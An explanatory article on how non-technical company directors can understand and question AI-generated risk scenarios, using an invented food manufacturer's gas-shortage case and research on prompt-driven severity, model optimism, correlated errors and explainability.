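# How non-technical directors can understand and challenge AI-generated risk scenarios

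## AI-generated scenarios and the committees that use them

A scenario describes a possible future, with figures, so that a company can work out how that future would affect it. Writing good scenarios used to take specialists a long time. With a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text and produces new text on request, a manager can now have a dozen scenarios within the hour, each with a story and a set of figures. An AI-generated scenario is one whose story, figures or both came from an AI system, usually a language model.

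Such a scenario may go to the company's risk committee, the group of board members who judge which dangers the business can bear and what to do about the rest. Many of them are non-technical directors, who know business or law, often very well, but cannot inspect or rebuild a statistical or AI model. They still have to decide what the company should do about the scenario, and people who study or advise boards disagree about how these directors can understand it well enough to challenge it.

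### What a committee does with a scenario

A forecast states what somebody expects, whereas a scenario describes events that its writer need not think likely. The TCFD Knowledge Hub, a website on the work of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, calls scenarios "hypothetical constructs". For a gas buyer, a forecast might put next winter's price 5% higher, while a scenario might cut off the gas for a month. The useful questions for a director are whether the events are bad enough for the company to learn something from them and whether the estimated loss follows from those events, not whether the scenario will come true.

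The TCFD's *Guidance on Scenario Analysis for Non-Financial Companies* (2020) describes scenario analysis as a way to learn how a company might perform under different hypothetical conditions. It lists contingency plans and trigger points, the events that set a plan in motion, among the practical products. Risk committees also use the loss in a scenario to help decide how much cash or unused credit to keep in reserve, how much insurance to buy, and how much of the company's fuel or currency to hedge (buy ahead at a fixed price). In Britain, scenario analysis can also inform the published accounts. BDO's *FRC guidance on going concern* includes scenario analysis and stress tests among the techniques for assessing whether a company can stay in business.

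The TCFD estimated that a typical scenario exercise took a handful of full-time staff three to nine months. By contrast, UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* quotes George Shinkle, a professor at UNSW Business School in Sydney, describing "a 20-minute AI conversation" that yields a dozen plausible futures. The AI conversation saves time, but it may leave nobody who can account for the figures, and this is easy to miss. A team that spends months on a scenario will probably have argued about most of the numbers in it, so somebody can explain to the committee why a figure was chosen.

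### One scenario from prompt to decision

An invented food manufacturer shows where choices arise. It makes an operating profit of £40m a year, and its bank loan carries a covenant, a promise to the lender that operating profit will not drop below £15m. Profit can therefore fall by up to £25m without breaching the covenant. After a breach, the bank could demand its money back or set harsher terms. The company's ovens and boilers run on gas, and the risk committee has asked management what a gas shortage would do.

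**The prompt.** An analyst in the risk team writes the prompt, which contains the instructions and background material the AI system works from. The analyst picks the hazard and the time span, decides which facts about the invented company to include, and chooses words such as "severe" or "plausible" that affect how bad the scenarios are. The analyst also chooses a method. Shinkle and his co-authors, Patrick Sharry and Chirag Gujarati, tested AI scenarios in seven runs of an executive MBA course and more than a dozen consulting sessions. According to UNSW BusinessThink, they distinguish three methods: a single request for finished scenarios, a stepwise request for trends, then uncertainties, then scenarios, and a version in which the AI also criticises and revises its own draft. The user can then change the scenarios' time horizon, simplify them or make their tone more provocative. A director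 normally sees neither the prompt nor the drafts the analyst discarded.

**The story and its numbers.** The language model returns two pages about a cold January, a damaged pipeline and a government that rations gas to industry. The text describes the scenario as "severe but manageable". The plant loses 30 production days and the energy bill rises by 60%. Those two figures are the scenario's severity, meaning how bad the shock is in numbers. Nobody at the invented company chose 30 days over 20 or 50. The model generated the figure, and the analyst found it reasonable and left it in. Leaving it in was also a choice, though it will not have felt like one. The word "manageable" deserves scrutiny, because it is a judgement about the company's finances made before anyone had worked out what the shortage would cost.

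**The loss model.** The finance team turns the shocks into money. Its loss model, the calculation that does this, is a short spreadsheet:

loss = (lost days × profit lost per day) + (energy bill × price rise × unhedged share)

Each lost day costs £0.4m in profit. The energy bill is £15m a year, and the invented company has hedged half of it, so the price rise hits only the other half. The sum is

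(30 × £0.4m) + (£15m × 60% × 50%) = £12m + £4.5m = £16.5m.

Operating profit falls to £23.5m, which is £8.5m above the level the covenant requires. Accountants call that margin headroom. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates company reporting in Britain, wants companies to disclose their headroom and the assumptions behind their forecast scenarios, according to FM magazine's *UK's FRC sets out guidance on viability, going concern disclosures*.

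An assumption is any number or relationship that a person or a model chose and that the result depends on. The assumptions behind the £16.5m come from three sources. The daily profit, the energy bill and the hedged share come from the invented company's own books, where an auditor could trace them. The 30 days and the 60% come from the language model. The finance team chose the formula, which is also an assumption. It adds the two shocks as though neither affected the other, but a plant that stands idle for a month burns less gas, and a supermarket that goes unsupplied for a month may find another supplier. Directors usually see the total and may see its two parts, but they don't see the formula, which stays in the spreadsheet.

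A risk manager condenses the scenario into a one- or two-page summary paper for the committee, containing a paragraph of story, the £16.5m figure, the phrase "severe but manageable" and a recommendation. The manager decides which of several scenarios to show, whether to list the assumptions, and whether to mention that an AI system wrote the scenario. Most directors see only this summary. Jørgensen (2026) points out in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that boards meet periodically, serve part-time and rely heavily on information from management. In PwC's annual survey of directors, *Governing what's next* (2026), 82% saw room to improve their board materials.

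The committee can decide to buy more gas ahead, insure against interrupted production, arrange a larger credit line, pay for a back-up fuel supply, or note the paper and do nothing more. Shinkle and his colleagues offer a procedure for making this decision. The committee scores a scenario from one to five on its probability, its effect on current business, its urgency and its disruption to strategy. It then compares the total with how much risk the company can bear and how much it is willing to take, and chooses one of five responses, from immediate action down to "ignore". With £8.5m of headroom and the word "manageable" on the page, the invented committee could easily justify a response near the bottom of that scale.

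Presentation can also have the opposite effect. UNSW BusinessThink reports a real case in which executives at a mid-sized manufacturer had not acted on bland supply-chain scenarios. They invested in local sourcing and digital resilience only after seeing an AI-written worst case, a geopolitical blockade lasting a year. They may have been right to spend the money, but they were moved by the scenario's vividness, which anyone can request in a prompt.

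### Language models and statistical generators

Board papers use "AI" to describe both language models, which write scenarios, and statistical generators, which simulate them. A director should find out which one produced a scenario, because the two kinds of tool produce numbers that mean different things.

*A Three-Factor Hull—White Scenario Generator for Macro-Financial Stress Forecasting* (Qadi, Schröder and Medda, 2026) describes a statistical generator for interest rates. Its equations are fitted to about fifteen years of weekly US rates on borrowing of different lengths, then run forward with random shocks to produce possible future paths. Further equations use each path to calculate share returns, inflation, the central bank's policy rate, economic activity and a measure of bank fragility. The result is a distribution showing how often each outcome occurs across the simulated paths.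 The paper contrasts this with regulators' stress tests, which use a handful of scenarios built by hand.

Historical data can show that a distribution is wrong. Qadi and colleagues tested theirs on data from 2017 to 2024, and the interest-rate part had the lowest error of the methods compared in 13 of 20 combinations of loan length and forecasting horizon. However, they also report that once the equations included each variable's own recent past, the path of interest rates added no measurable forecasting power from week to week. They value the generator for answering scenario questions such as "what if rates did this?"

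Given suitable data on gas prices and supply failures, a generator of this kind might show the invented manufacturer losing more than £25m in, say, 3% of simulated winters. A language model can call such a loss "a one-in-thirty event", but that figure isn't based on a count of winters unless somebody has supplied one. However, a language model will readily describe a kind of shortage that has never happened, while a generator fitted to past data is of little use for this.

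Published accounts of boardroom practice tend not to distinguish between the two tools. *Three ways artificial intelligence is transforming boards* (2025), from the Swiss business school IMD, describes bank and insurance boards that use "AI simulations" to stress-test their portfolios, and directors who can call up scenarios on demand instead of waiting for the annual slides. That description could fit either tool.

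### How common the practice is

The most quoted figure, that 63% used AI for scenario development, comes from *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a white paper by the World Economic Forum and the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. It is based on a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight experts, people who explore possible futures professionally, in 55 countries. The 63% covers only respondents who already used AI in their foresight work, about two-thirds of the total. That is roughly 42% of everyone surveyed, or some 70 people. The respondents belonged to professional foresight networks, one of them a network of government officials, so the figure is a poor guide to how risk departments in ordinary companies use AI.

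The World Economic Forum reports that about half of the experts used off-the-shelf tools such as Copilot and ChatGPT, and that only 27% of the AI users had formal ethical guidelines at their organisation. Staff at the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory (OPSI) have published a method for producing scenarios almost instantly, and they call the techniques "experimental and unproven".

Corporate risk managers seem to be further behind. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey by Airmic, the British association for risk and insurance managers, received 53 responses in April 2026. About 26% of respondents had adopted generative AI, which includes language models, and 5% used technology for advanced analytics and predictive modelling. The sample is so small that 5% is two or three people, but if the pattern holds, a company like the invented manufacturer is more likely to get its gas scenario from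 a chatbot than from a simulation.

Boards report little use of AI in their scenario planning. Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026) surveyed about 200 directors of US public companies in September and October 2025. Over the previous five years, 84% had changed their approach to scenario planning, mostly by widening its scope or spending more time on it, and 10% had brought in AI tools. Diligent, a software firm that partnered on the survey and sells AI tools to boards, announced the result under the title *Boards Double Down on Scenario Planning, but 90% Lack AI Tools*. The title overstates the result, because the question asked directors to select the ways their planning had changed, not which tools they had.

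Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports a survey run with the Society for Corporate Governance in March and April 2026. The respondents, mainly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, represented 92 US-listed and other public companies. Of the 61 who answered a question about oversight work, 8% (about five companies) knew of their board using AI for scenario analysis or stress testing in the previous six months, and 72% were unsure whether their board had used AI for any of the listed oversight tasks. Some respondents' comments suggested that the AI use they knew of was by management or governance staff preparing board papers, which is where the gas scenario came from. None of these surveys measures how many risk papers contain an AI-generated scenario. If corporate secretaries cannot tell, a director reading the paper the night before is unlikely to be able to.

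Directors' own use of AI is also growing fast. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a June 2026 survey of 104 US directors, in which the share using generative AI for board work over a six-month period had risen to 82%, from 66% the previous September. Among risk committee members, 37% had used it to draft or sharpen questions for management, compared with 20% of other directors. PwC's figures are much lower. *Using AI in the Boardroom* (2025), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports PwC's 2025 finding that 35% of directors said their boards had brought AI into their oversight role, with scenario modelling among the uses. PwC put the share at 40% in 2026. The gap is probably due to the wording of the questions, since a director who asks a chatbot to explain a term has used AI in board work even if the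 board hasn't adopted it.

Some go well beyond that. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Lloyds Banking Group acknowledged in April that it uses an AI agent to support boardroom work, including analysis before high-level meetings, and that a director at another company asks an AI to argue against every acquisition. A director who uses AI in this way could easily receive the invented manufacturer's gas scenario, and then one language model would have written the paper and another would have suggested the questions about it.

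### Four views of the director's job

Tests have found measurable faults in AI-generated scenarios, so somebody has to challenge them, but people disagree about what role non-technical directors should play. Some think directors need an understandable and accurate explanation of how the model reached its output before they can question that output sensibly. Others would have directors test the assumptions without examining the model itself, changing the 30 days or the 60% to see what it takes to push the loss past £25m. A third group favours organised disagreement, in which named people are assigned to attack the scenario and the committee keeps a written record of what they say. A fourth group, with bank supervisors' rules and directors' legal duties in mind, would rely on independent specialists with the authority to force changes, and would have directors make sure that the specialists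 did the work.

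## What tests of an AI scenario generator found

In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, Soleimani (2025) asked language models to write recession scenarios for seven countries, then used a fixed calculation to turn each scenario into an investment loss. The first version appeared in December 2025. The second, from October 2026, uses a newer model and corrects several points in the first, and its assessment is much less positive.

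The study deals with shares and bonds, not ovens and boilers, but its steps match those at the invented food manufacturer.

### From thirty prompts to a loss

Soleimani wrote 30 prompt templates, each with a different storyline, such as a cyber attack, a trade disruption or a credit squeeze. Each template included a severity band, an indicative range for how far economic growth should fall short of the International Monetary Fund's forecast. Eight templates asked for a "contained" shock, 17 for a "severe" one and five for a "systemic" one. Each template had four versions for each G7 country, with and without data on similar economies and with and without recent news headlines. That makes 840 intended scenarios per run.

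Two models wrote the scenarios: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. Each scenario had to include growth, inflation and the interest rate in the last quarter of 2027, a paragraph of explanation and a list of threatened industries. An automatic filter then rejected 0.2% of GPT's scenarios and 11.4% of Llama's as malformed or self-contradictory. The filter only checks that the numbers are well formed and don't clash, so Soleimani does not treat GPT's pass rate as a sign of realism.

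The loss calculation does not use a language model. It measures how far each scenario departs from the official forecast, converts that gap into pressure on market prices, and simulates 20,000 versions of the following quarter for two portfolios, one of which holds 60% American shares, 30% US government bonds and 10% gold. The simulations give each portfolio's value-at-risk, which here means the loss that only the worst 5% of quarters exceed. Based on market history since 2004, the share, bond and gold portfolio has a value-at-risk of 4.9% of its value. Under the average GPT scenario, the figure was 3.94 times as large, or about 19%. This ratio is called the "multiple", and a multiple of 1 would mean that the scenario made a bad quarter no worse than usual.

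### Severity came mostly from the prompt

Soleimani used a statistic called partial eta squared to find out what drove the multiples. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in a result that goes with one factor, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. The shares can add up to more than 1 because each is calculated separately. For GPT, the choice of prompt template scored 0.87 and the choice of country 0.14. The extra economic data and the headlines scored almost zero.

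Soleimani warns that the design of the experiment inflates the 0.87. The templates told the model how bad the recession should be, so the high score shows that the model followed them. In the study's words, "a capable instruction-following model returns approximately the number it was asked for". GPT's average shock in each group was within 0.2 percentage points of the middle of the requested band, even though the bands were two, four and five points wide and the prompt told the model not to default to the middle. Llama's template score was only 0.40, but its numbers were much more scattered, which lowers the statistic however strongly the prompt affects them. The two scores therefore can't show which model relied more on its instructions.

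A further run is more informative because it removed only the bands. The average shortfall in growth shrank from 3.85 points to 2.20, the scenarios became much more alike, and the multiple fell by 17%. GPT still labelled 95% of these scenarios "severe" and none "contained", the mildest label. Yet these recessions were hardly deeper than the ones it had labelled "contained" with the bands in place, which had an average shortfall of 1.98 points.

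Nobody knows which set of recessions is more realistic, as Soleimani acknowledges. The committee's problem is that a word like "severe" in the prompt is a poor substitute for a number. The analyst at the invented manufacturer asked for a severe scenario but gave no range for lost production days, so the 30 days arose in the same way as the milder recessions. Nobody has tested whether language models also produce milder scenarios for gas shortages.

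The worst cases depended even more clearly on the prompts. The ten GPT scenarios that did the most damage to the share, bond and gold portfolio all came from one template about a currency and funding crisis spreading from emerging markets. They covered five countries, so a summary paper could have presented them as a varied set. Without that template, the committee would have seen a milder "worst case" and had no way of noticing that a more severe one was missing.

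In the main run, the headlines given to the AI had no detectable effect on the losses. Soleimani attributes this to the study's design, because the bands fixed the size of the shock and the text itself could affect the loss only through a term worth less than 0.6% of it. When the bands were removed, headlines had a small effect. Managers may reassure a committee that the AI had access to the latest news. That news may well improve the story, but members can infer little about the loss figure from a mention of it in the paper.

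### Faults that the prose hides

Soleimani found only a weak link between how alarming a GPT scenario sounded and how far growth fell in it, although directors will naturally assume the two go together. A second program, a text classifier, read only the explanation and scored how serious it sounded. Across all GPT scenarios, the correlation between that score and the fall in growth was about 0.12, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Moving from the calmest text to the most alarming changed the growth figure by only about 0.8 points, although the shocks ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 points. The severe and systemic scenarios, nearly three-quarters of the total, showed no reliable link. The contained scenarios showed a strong one, at 0.85 after a correction for the narrow spread of the numbers, but it weakened to 0.65 when the experiment was run again.

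GPT's label and the classifier's rating differed for a Canadian scenario in the study. In the scenario, losses in American corporate credit spread to Canadian banks, house prices and exports, and growth falls to −3.8%, 5.7 points below forecast. GPT labelled it "systemic", the most severe label available, but based on the explanation, the classifier rated "stress" a better description than "crisis".

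The link between story and number may look weak partly because of errors in the classifier. Nobody has checked its scores against economists' judgement, and it never rated any scenario as normal. Even so, the finding matters for boards, because the committee debates the story while the number goes into the capital plan. A director could carefully read the invented manufacturer's two pages about the damaged pipeline and still learn nothing about whether 30 days is the right figure.

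**Arithmetic.** A scenario can state both a result, such as growth of −3.8%, and the change from the forecast, and the two should agree. GPT's always did, but in 89.5% of Llama's accepted scenarios they differed by more than half a percentage point on at least one of the three variables. This affected the losses. The average multiple dropped from 4.28 to 3.99 when the calculation used the changes Llama stated instead of those its figures implied, though the filter also let through a slightly different set of scenarios. The text reads well either way, and an automatic cross-check found the problem. In a short paper, a director could find it with a calculator. If the invented manufacturer's scenario had a £15m energy bill rising "by 60%, to £21m", one of those figures would have to be wrong, because a 60% rise gives £24m.

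**Differences between countries.** GPT generated a fairly similar recession for every country, but measuring the shortfall from forecast growth made countries with higher forecasts look more fragile. The American economy shrank by 2% in these scenarios and the Italian one by 3%. Because forecast growth was about 2.1% for the United States and 0.5% for Italy, the average shortfall was 4.1 points for the United States and only 3.5 for Italy. Differences in the forecasts explain 84% of the differences between the country averages. Seven countries make a small sample, though the pattern held when Soleimani dropped any one of them. In a more direct test on Llama, the country differences almost vanished when the calculation used its stated changes. A company that compares its divisions in this way could move money towards one that looks safer only because its forecast was lower.

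**Repeatability.** Soleimani also ran the whole GPT experiment twice with the same prompts, data and settings. The averages hardly changed, with a multiple of 4.058 in one run and 4.064 in the other. Individual scenarios varied more, which matters because boards usually see one or three scenarios, not the average of 838. Only 54% of the growth shocks were identical and 57% of the titles matched. Most of the differences were small, averaging under 0.2 points, but the largest were 1.3 points for growth and 3.8 for the interest rate.

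For the invented manufacturer, a second request might return 45 lost days instead of 30. The loss would then be (45 × £0.4m) + £4.5m = £22.5m, and the headroom above the loan covenant would shrink from £8.5m to £2.5m. Both versions could be described as "severe but manageable". Running the prompt several more times takes almost no effort, and a committee about to base a decision on one named scenario has good reason to ask management to do it.

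### How much the loss model mattered

The multiples also depended on how far shares were assumed to fall for each percentage point of lost growth, which Soleimani set by hand at 3.5%. With the same scenarios, assuming a fall of 2% gave an average multiple of 3.5, and assuming 5% gave 4.6. An attempt to estimate the figure from 43 quarters of American data failed. The data implied a value between −0.24% and +0.12%, a range that includes zero and excludes every value the study used. The study therefore describes each multiple as "a hand-set constant applied to a prompt-set deviation".

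The choice of benchmark had an even larger effect. A multiple compares the scenario's loss with the loss in an ordinary bad quarter, which can reasonably be estimated in several ways. For the share, bond and gold portfolio, using the full market history since 2004 gives a multiple of 3.94. Giving recent days more weight lowers it to 2.55, and modelling how turbulent days cluster together lowers it to 2.43. The scenario's loss is about 19% in all three cases, but the ordinary loss rises from 4.9% to roughly 7.9%.

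| Version of the calculation | Average value-at-risk multiple | Portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Main GPT run | 4.06 | Both |
| Same prompts, run again | 4.06 | Both |
| Llama in place of GPT | 4.28 | Both |
| No severity bands in the prompts | 3.36 | Both |
| Shares fall 2% per point of lost growth | 3.48 | Both |
| Shares fall 5% per point of lost growth | 4.61 | Both |
| Starting interest rate one point lower | 4.31 | Both |
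| Starting interest rate one point higher | 3.81 | Both |
| Main GPT run, full-history benchmark | 3.94 | Shares, bonds and gold |
| Main GPT run, turbulence-clustering benchmark | 2.43 | Shares, bonds and gold |

Replacing the benchmark, which involves no AI, changed the result by 38%, while replacing one AI model with the other changed it by 5%. A committee that focuses on which chatbot management used could therefore miss the assumption that affects the result most. Statisticians have systematic methods for finding that assumption. Soleimani mostly changed one thing at a time, which was enough to show that the benchmark mattered more than the choice of AI model.

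The calculation moves the whole range of outcomes downwards but produces fewer outliers than real markets do. In real market history, the average loss in the worst 5% of quarters was 1.86 times the value-at-risk, compared with only 1.15 times in the simulated scenarios. A large multiple therefore doesn't mean that the scenarios adequately cover the disasters beyond it.

### Limits of the study and its earlier version

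Soleimani tested two compact models, one of them released in 2024, and ran GPT-5.6-luna with its reasoning switched off, so it answered without first working through the problem. Stronger models, which the study did not test, may produce more coherent scenarios. It is less clear that they would stop returning whatever severity the user requests, since better models follow instructions more closely. The study also covered only one time horizon and English-language news, and no expert rated the scenarios. Soleimani says the study shows that the scenarios are coherent and their averages are repeatable, but not whether the scenarios are good.

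The abstract of the first version, from December 2025, credited the models with "coherent and country-specific stress narratives" and presented the scenarios as a scalable complement to traditional stress tests. That version used an older model, GPT-5-mini, and reported multiples mostly between 1.1 and 1.5, well below those of the 2008 financial crisis. In the October 2026 version, the central multiples are close to the 2008 level, which Soleimani attributes to the hand-set 3.5%. The new version drops the claim about country-specific scenarios and the description of one run as "deterministic", meaning exactly repeatable. It also corrects the loss model, which previously ignored every scenario in which inflation or interest rates fell. About a third of the new scenarios have movements in both directions.

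Much of the apparent finding about AI therefore came from one person's calculation, and that person took ten months to say so. Few risk departments will examine their own scenario tool as thoroughly. According to the revised study, language models are still useful for describing how a shock spreads and which industries it reaches. GPT mentioned the same ten industries most often in both runs, with banks and commercial property at the top, but nobody has checked whether these were the right ones.

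One way to test a scenario generator is to start it from a past date and compare its scenarios with what followed. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, did this with a program that is not a language model. It takes a list of possible events and rules about who can do what, and works out every distinct outcome that a set number of events can reach. Starting from 1 January 2021, with six countries and up to five events, it produced conflicts between five of the 15 possible pairs of countries. These included all three wars that broke out among the six countries in the next five years. A second exercise asked how trouble on shipping routes could affect a manufacturer's stock of parts. Its scenarios included the Suez Canal blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but not the production stops of January 2024.

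The test is fairer than most, but it wasn't blind, because Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote their rules after the events, when everybody knew that a ship could get stuck in the canal. The miss also matters, because stopped production is the part that a manufacturer's risk committee would have cared about.

### Optimism and trend-following

If language models are biased towards good news, the scenarios they generate without a number as an anchor will tend to be too mild. There is some evidence of this bias, but it is patchier than the headlines suggest.

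Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now old, ten years of monthly returns on a share and asked for a forecast. Over 500 such cases, its forecasts were too optimistic, averaging 2.0% when the returns it had been given averaged 1.38% and those that followed averaged 1.12%. The model also gave a range that should have contained the outcome 80% of the time but did so 69% of the time. The direction of the misses matters to a risk committee. The outcome was above the range in 19% of cases and below it in 11%, when each figure should have been 10%, so the model was about right on how often returns would be very poor.

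GPT-4o also followed trends. In 1,283 contests to rank ten shares by their next week's return, it put the most weight on the latest weeks, although recent winners in this data tended to fall back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved similarly when they forecast the whole market. Chen and colleagues tried several prompts to correct this tendency, and the best reduced it by about 30%. A stress scenario is meant to imagine a break in the latest trend, so a model that extends the trend is poorly suited to writing one.

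Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested more recent models in *OptimismBench*. They asked 16 models for the probability that a venture would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%. By their measure, 14 models were optimistic, and two of Anthropic's larger ones, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, were pessimistic. The measure adds the two answers and subtracts 100, so a model that gave success 60% and failure 60% would count as 20 points optimistic while favouring neither. The test therefore shows that the models' probabilities are inconsistent, which is itself a problem, but it is weak evidence of optimism or pessimism.

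Cho and Koshiyama also found that adding one sentence of favourable or unfavourable background moved the estimates more than 20 points apart in both models they tested this way. When the question stated the actual success rate, every model repeated it correctly, whereas explicitly warning GPT-5.4 about optimism removed only about a third of its measured bias. For the invented manufacturer, these results suggest putting the record of past gas interruptions into the prompt instead of asking the model to be realistic.

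People share some of these failings. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) used a language model to imitate individual finance chiefs who answer a quarterly American survey. For the first quarter of 2020, just before the pandemic hit the economy, neither the imitations nor the real finance chiefs showed a drop in optimism. A single quarter is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect a model to give warnings that the people it learned from did not give.

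*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) makes a more hopeful case, arguing that a language model can draw on millions of comparable situations, while a manager has only a limited career to go on. It cites research by Allen and McDonald in which models beat human decision-makers in strategic simulations. But those simulations had well-defined payoffs, which a scenario about an event that has never happened lacks, so the models' success is weak evidence that they can generate good scenarios of that kind.

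### Sameness across models and companies

Checking an odd scenario by asking a second model, or by comparing scenarios with a competitor, helps little if all the models make similar mistakes. Soleimani warns that scenario collections at different institutions could be far more alike than their varied stories suggest, because the severity depends on the prompt and the prompts may well be similar.

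Asking the same model repeatedly adds very little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model answered forecasting questions and traded on their answers. Their errors overlapped so much that the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone.

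Changing supplier helps somewhat, because models from different suppliers make less similar errors. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared the errors of four Claude models from Anthropic and two Qwen models from Alibaba. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.42 for events before their training data ended and 0.62 for later events, which none of the models could have read about. The errors were less alike in pairs of one Claude and one Qwen model, but their correlation also rose, from 0.32 to 0.53, probably because models without specific knowledge make similar safe guesses. Scenarios concern the future, so the higher figures are the relevant ones.

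Better models may not solve this. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, found that models agreed with one another even though each answered separately. It also cites a comparison by Kim and colleagues of more than 300 language models, in which the larger and more accurate models made the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies. It reports that agreement between models has also proved a weak sign of a correct answer to medical questions. If management says that three AI systems produced much the same gas scenario, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three engineers would be.

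Researchers disagree about how similar AI models' answers are on writing tasks, as opposed to forecasting. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to a large number of models and found strikingly similar answers, some of which shared long passages. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that two answers to the same question always resemble each other to some degree. By their count, 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's threshold for similarity. The original study's pairs passed two to three times as often, so the objection doesn't explain all of the similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers involved a river.

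Schaeffer and colleagues also found rarer answers, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. This is encouraging for scenario work. An analyst who asks for a gas shortage scenario will probably get a familiar one, with a cold winter and a broken pipeline. An analyst who asks for six shortages with six different causes is more likely to see something new.

Readers can't easily tell from a single paper whether its AI-generated scenarios lack originality. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), workers gave 450 AI-written scenarios about risks in their own jobs 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 2.96 for originality. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) found that experts could not tell machine-written scenarios about European ecology from human ones, although GPT-4's vocabulary was the least varied. Those models are several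 generations old, and newer ones presumably write more convincingly. Readers may not learn much from a plausible scenario if it contains only what they already expected.

Sameness becomes more serious when many firms act on the same advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) argues that if many decision-makers consult the same few models before deciding, their views amount to only about three to five independent opinions, or fewer where the models agree. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared algorithm can leave everybody worse off even if it is better than each user's own method, because all the users then make the same mistakes. Suppose the invented manufacturer, its competitors and its bank all prepare for the same one-month gas shortage. They might all reserve the same back-up fuel, and none of them would have considered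 a packaging shortage.

The same thing can happen inside one company. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 AI agents use different methods to build a portfolio. It warns that errors in a shared language model could turn them into "a single hidden bet", and recommends using models from different suppliers and adding conventional calculations that don't depend on a language model. This advice applies fairly directly to scenarios, where a person who knows the gas network would count as another independent source.

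### Errors that reached a government

No public case yet shows that a faulty AI-generated scenario misled a board. The nearest well-documented example is a report that Deloitte's Australian firm wrote for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations under a contract worth about A$440,000. The department published it in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, errors that appeared to come from AI.

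The report had passed through a large professional firm and a government department before an outsider, Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media (Newsday, 2025). A revised version appeared in October. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department in a letter dated 14 October. The refund was just over A$97,000, CFO Dive reported, or about 22% of the original contract.

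Rudge knew the field, and the errors he was dealing with were ones an outsider could prove by checking whether a paper exists. The figure of 30 lost days for the invented manufacturer has no footnote, so a director would first have to ask where it came from.

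## The view that directors need an explanation of the model

Nobody at the invented manufacturer can explain why its gas scenario has 30 lost production days rather than 20 or 50. People who think directors need an explanation of the model believe this alone makes the £16.5m loss estimate unfit to support a board decision.

### Accountability and understanding

A board is accountable for the company's decisions and can't hand that duty to a program or its supplier. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about banks and insurers, whose boards and senior managers remain ultimately accountable for the firm's use of AI. Being accountable for a decision means giving reasons for it. Suppose the invented committee leaves its credit line unchanged, and gas rationing then causes the company to breach its loan covenant. Directors who tell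 the bank that "the model put the loss at £16.5m" have given a reason only if they can also explain why they believed the model.

The fullest recent version of this case is *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. The paper gives its writers' views, not official policy. It says that a supervisor is "unlikely to trust" an AI model if nobody can understand its results. It cites the Swiss regulator FINMA, which points out that people cannot critically assess a result they can neither understand nor reproduce. On this argument, directors need an explanation of a result before they can challenge it. The paper also reports a survey in which half of British financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had built it. The invented manufacturer,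 which rents its language model, is in the same position.

Comparing the model with human experts strengthens the case for explanation more than it weakens it. Directors already rely on engineers and actuaries whose work they could never redo, but a committee can question an engineer, who has a professional reputation to protect and will usually give the real reason she chose 30 days. A language model will also produce a reason on request, but that reason may have had nothing to do with the figure. The comparison therefore also raises the standard that an explanation has to meet.

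### Definitions of explainability

Explainability is roughly the degree to which someone can explain, in terms a person can understand, how a model produced its output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no agreed definition, and the ones they compare differ on who should understand what.

In 2021, five American agencies (the Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC) defined explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs" in their *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The definition doesn't specify who should be able to understand the explanation, so a diagram that only an engineer can read might satisfy it. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* says that people affected by an AI system, such as a customer refused a loan, should get plain information that lets them understand the output and,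 if it harms them, challenge it. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) takes a position between these two. It asks for "meaningful explanations", which give understandable, transparent and relevant insights into how the system makes decisions or predictions.

The British definition suits non-technical directors best. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) defines explainability as how well people can understand a model's workings "in nontechnical terms". The document applies only to certain banks and investment firms, but any company's risk committee could use the phrase.

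None of these wordings explicitly requires the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the model's output. A director could receive an explanation that is simple, relevant, free of jargon and plausible, but that describes something the model never did.

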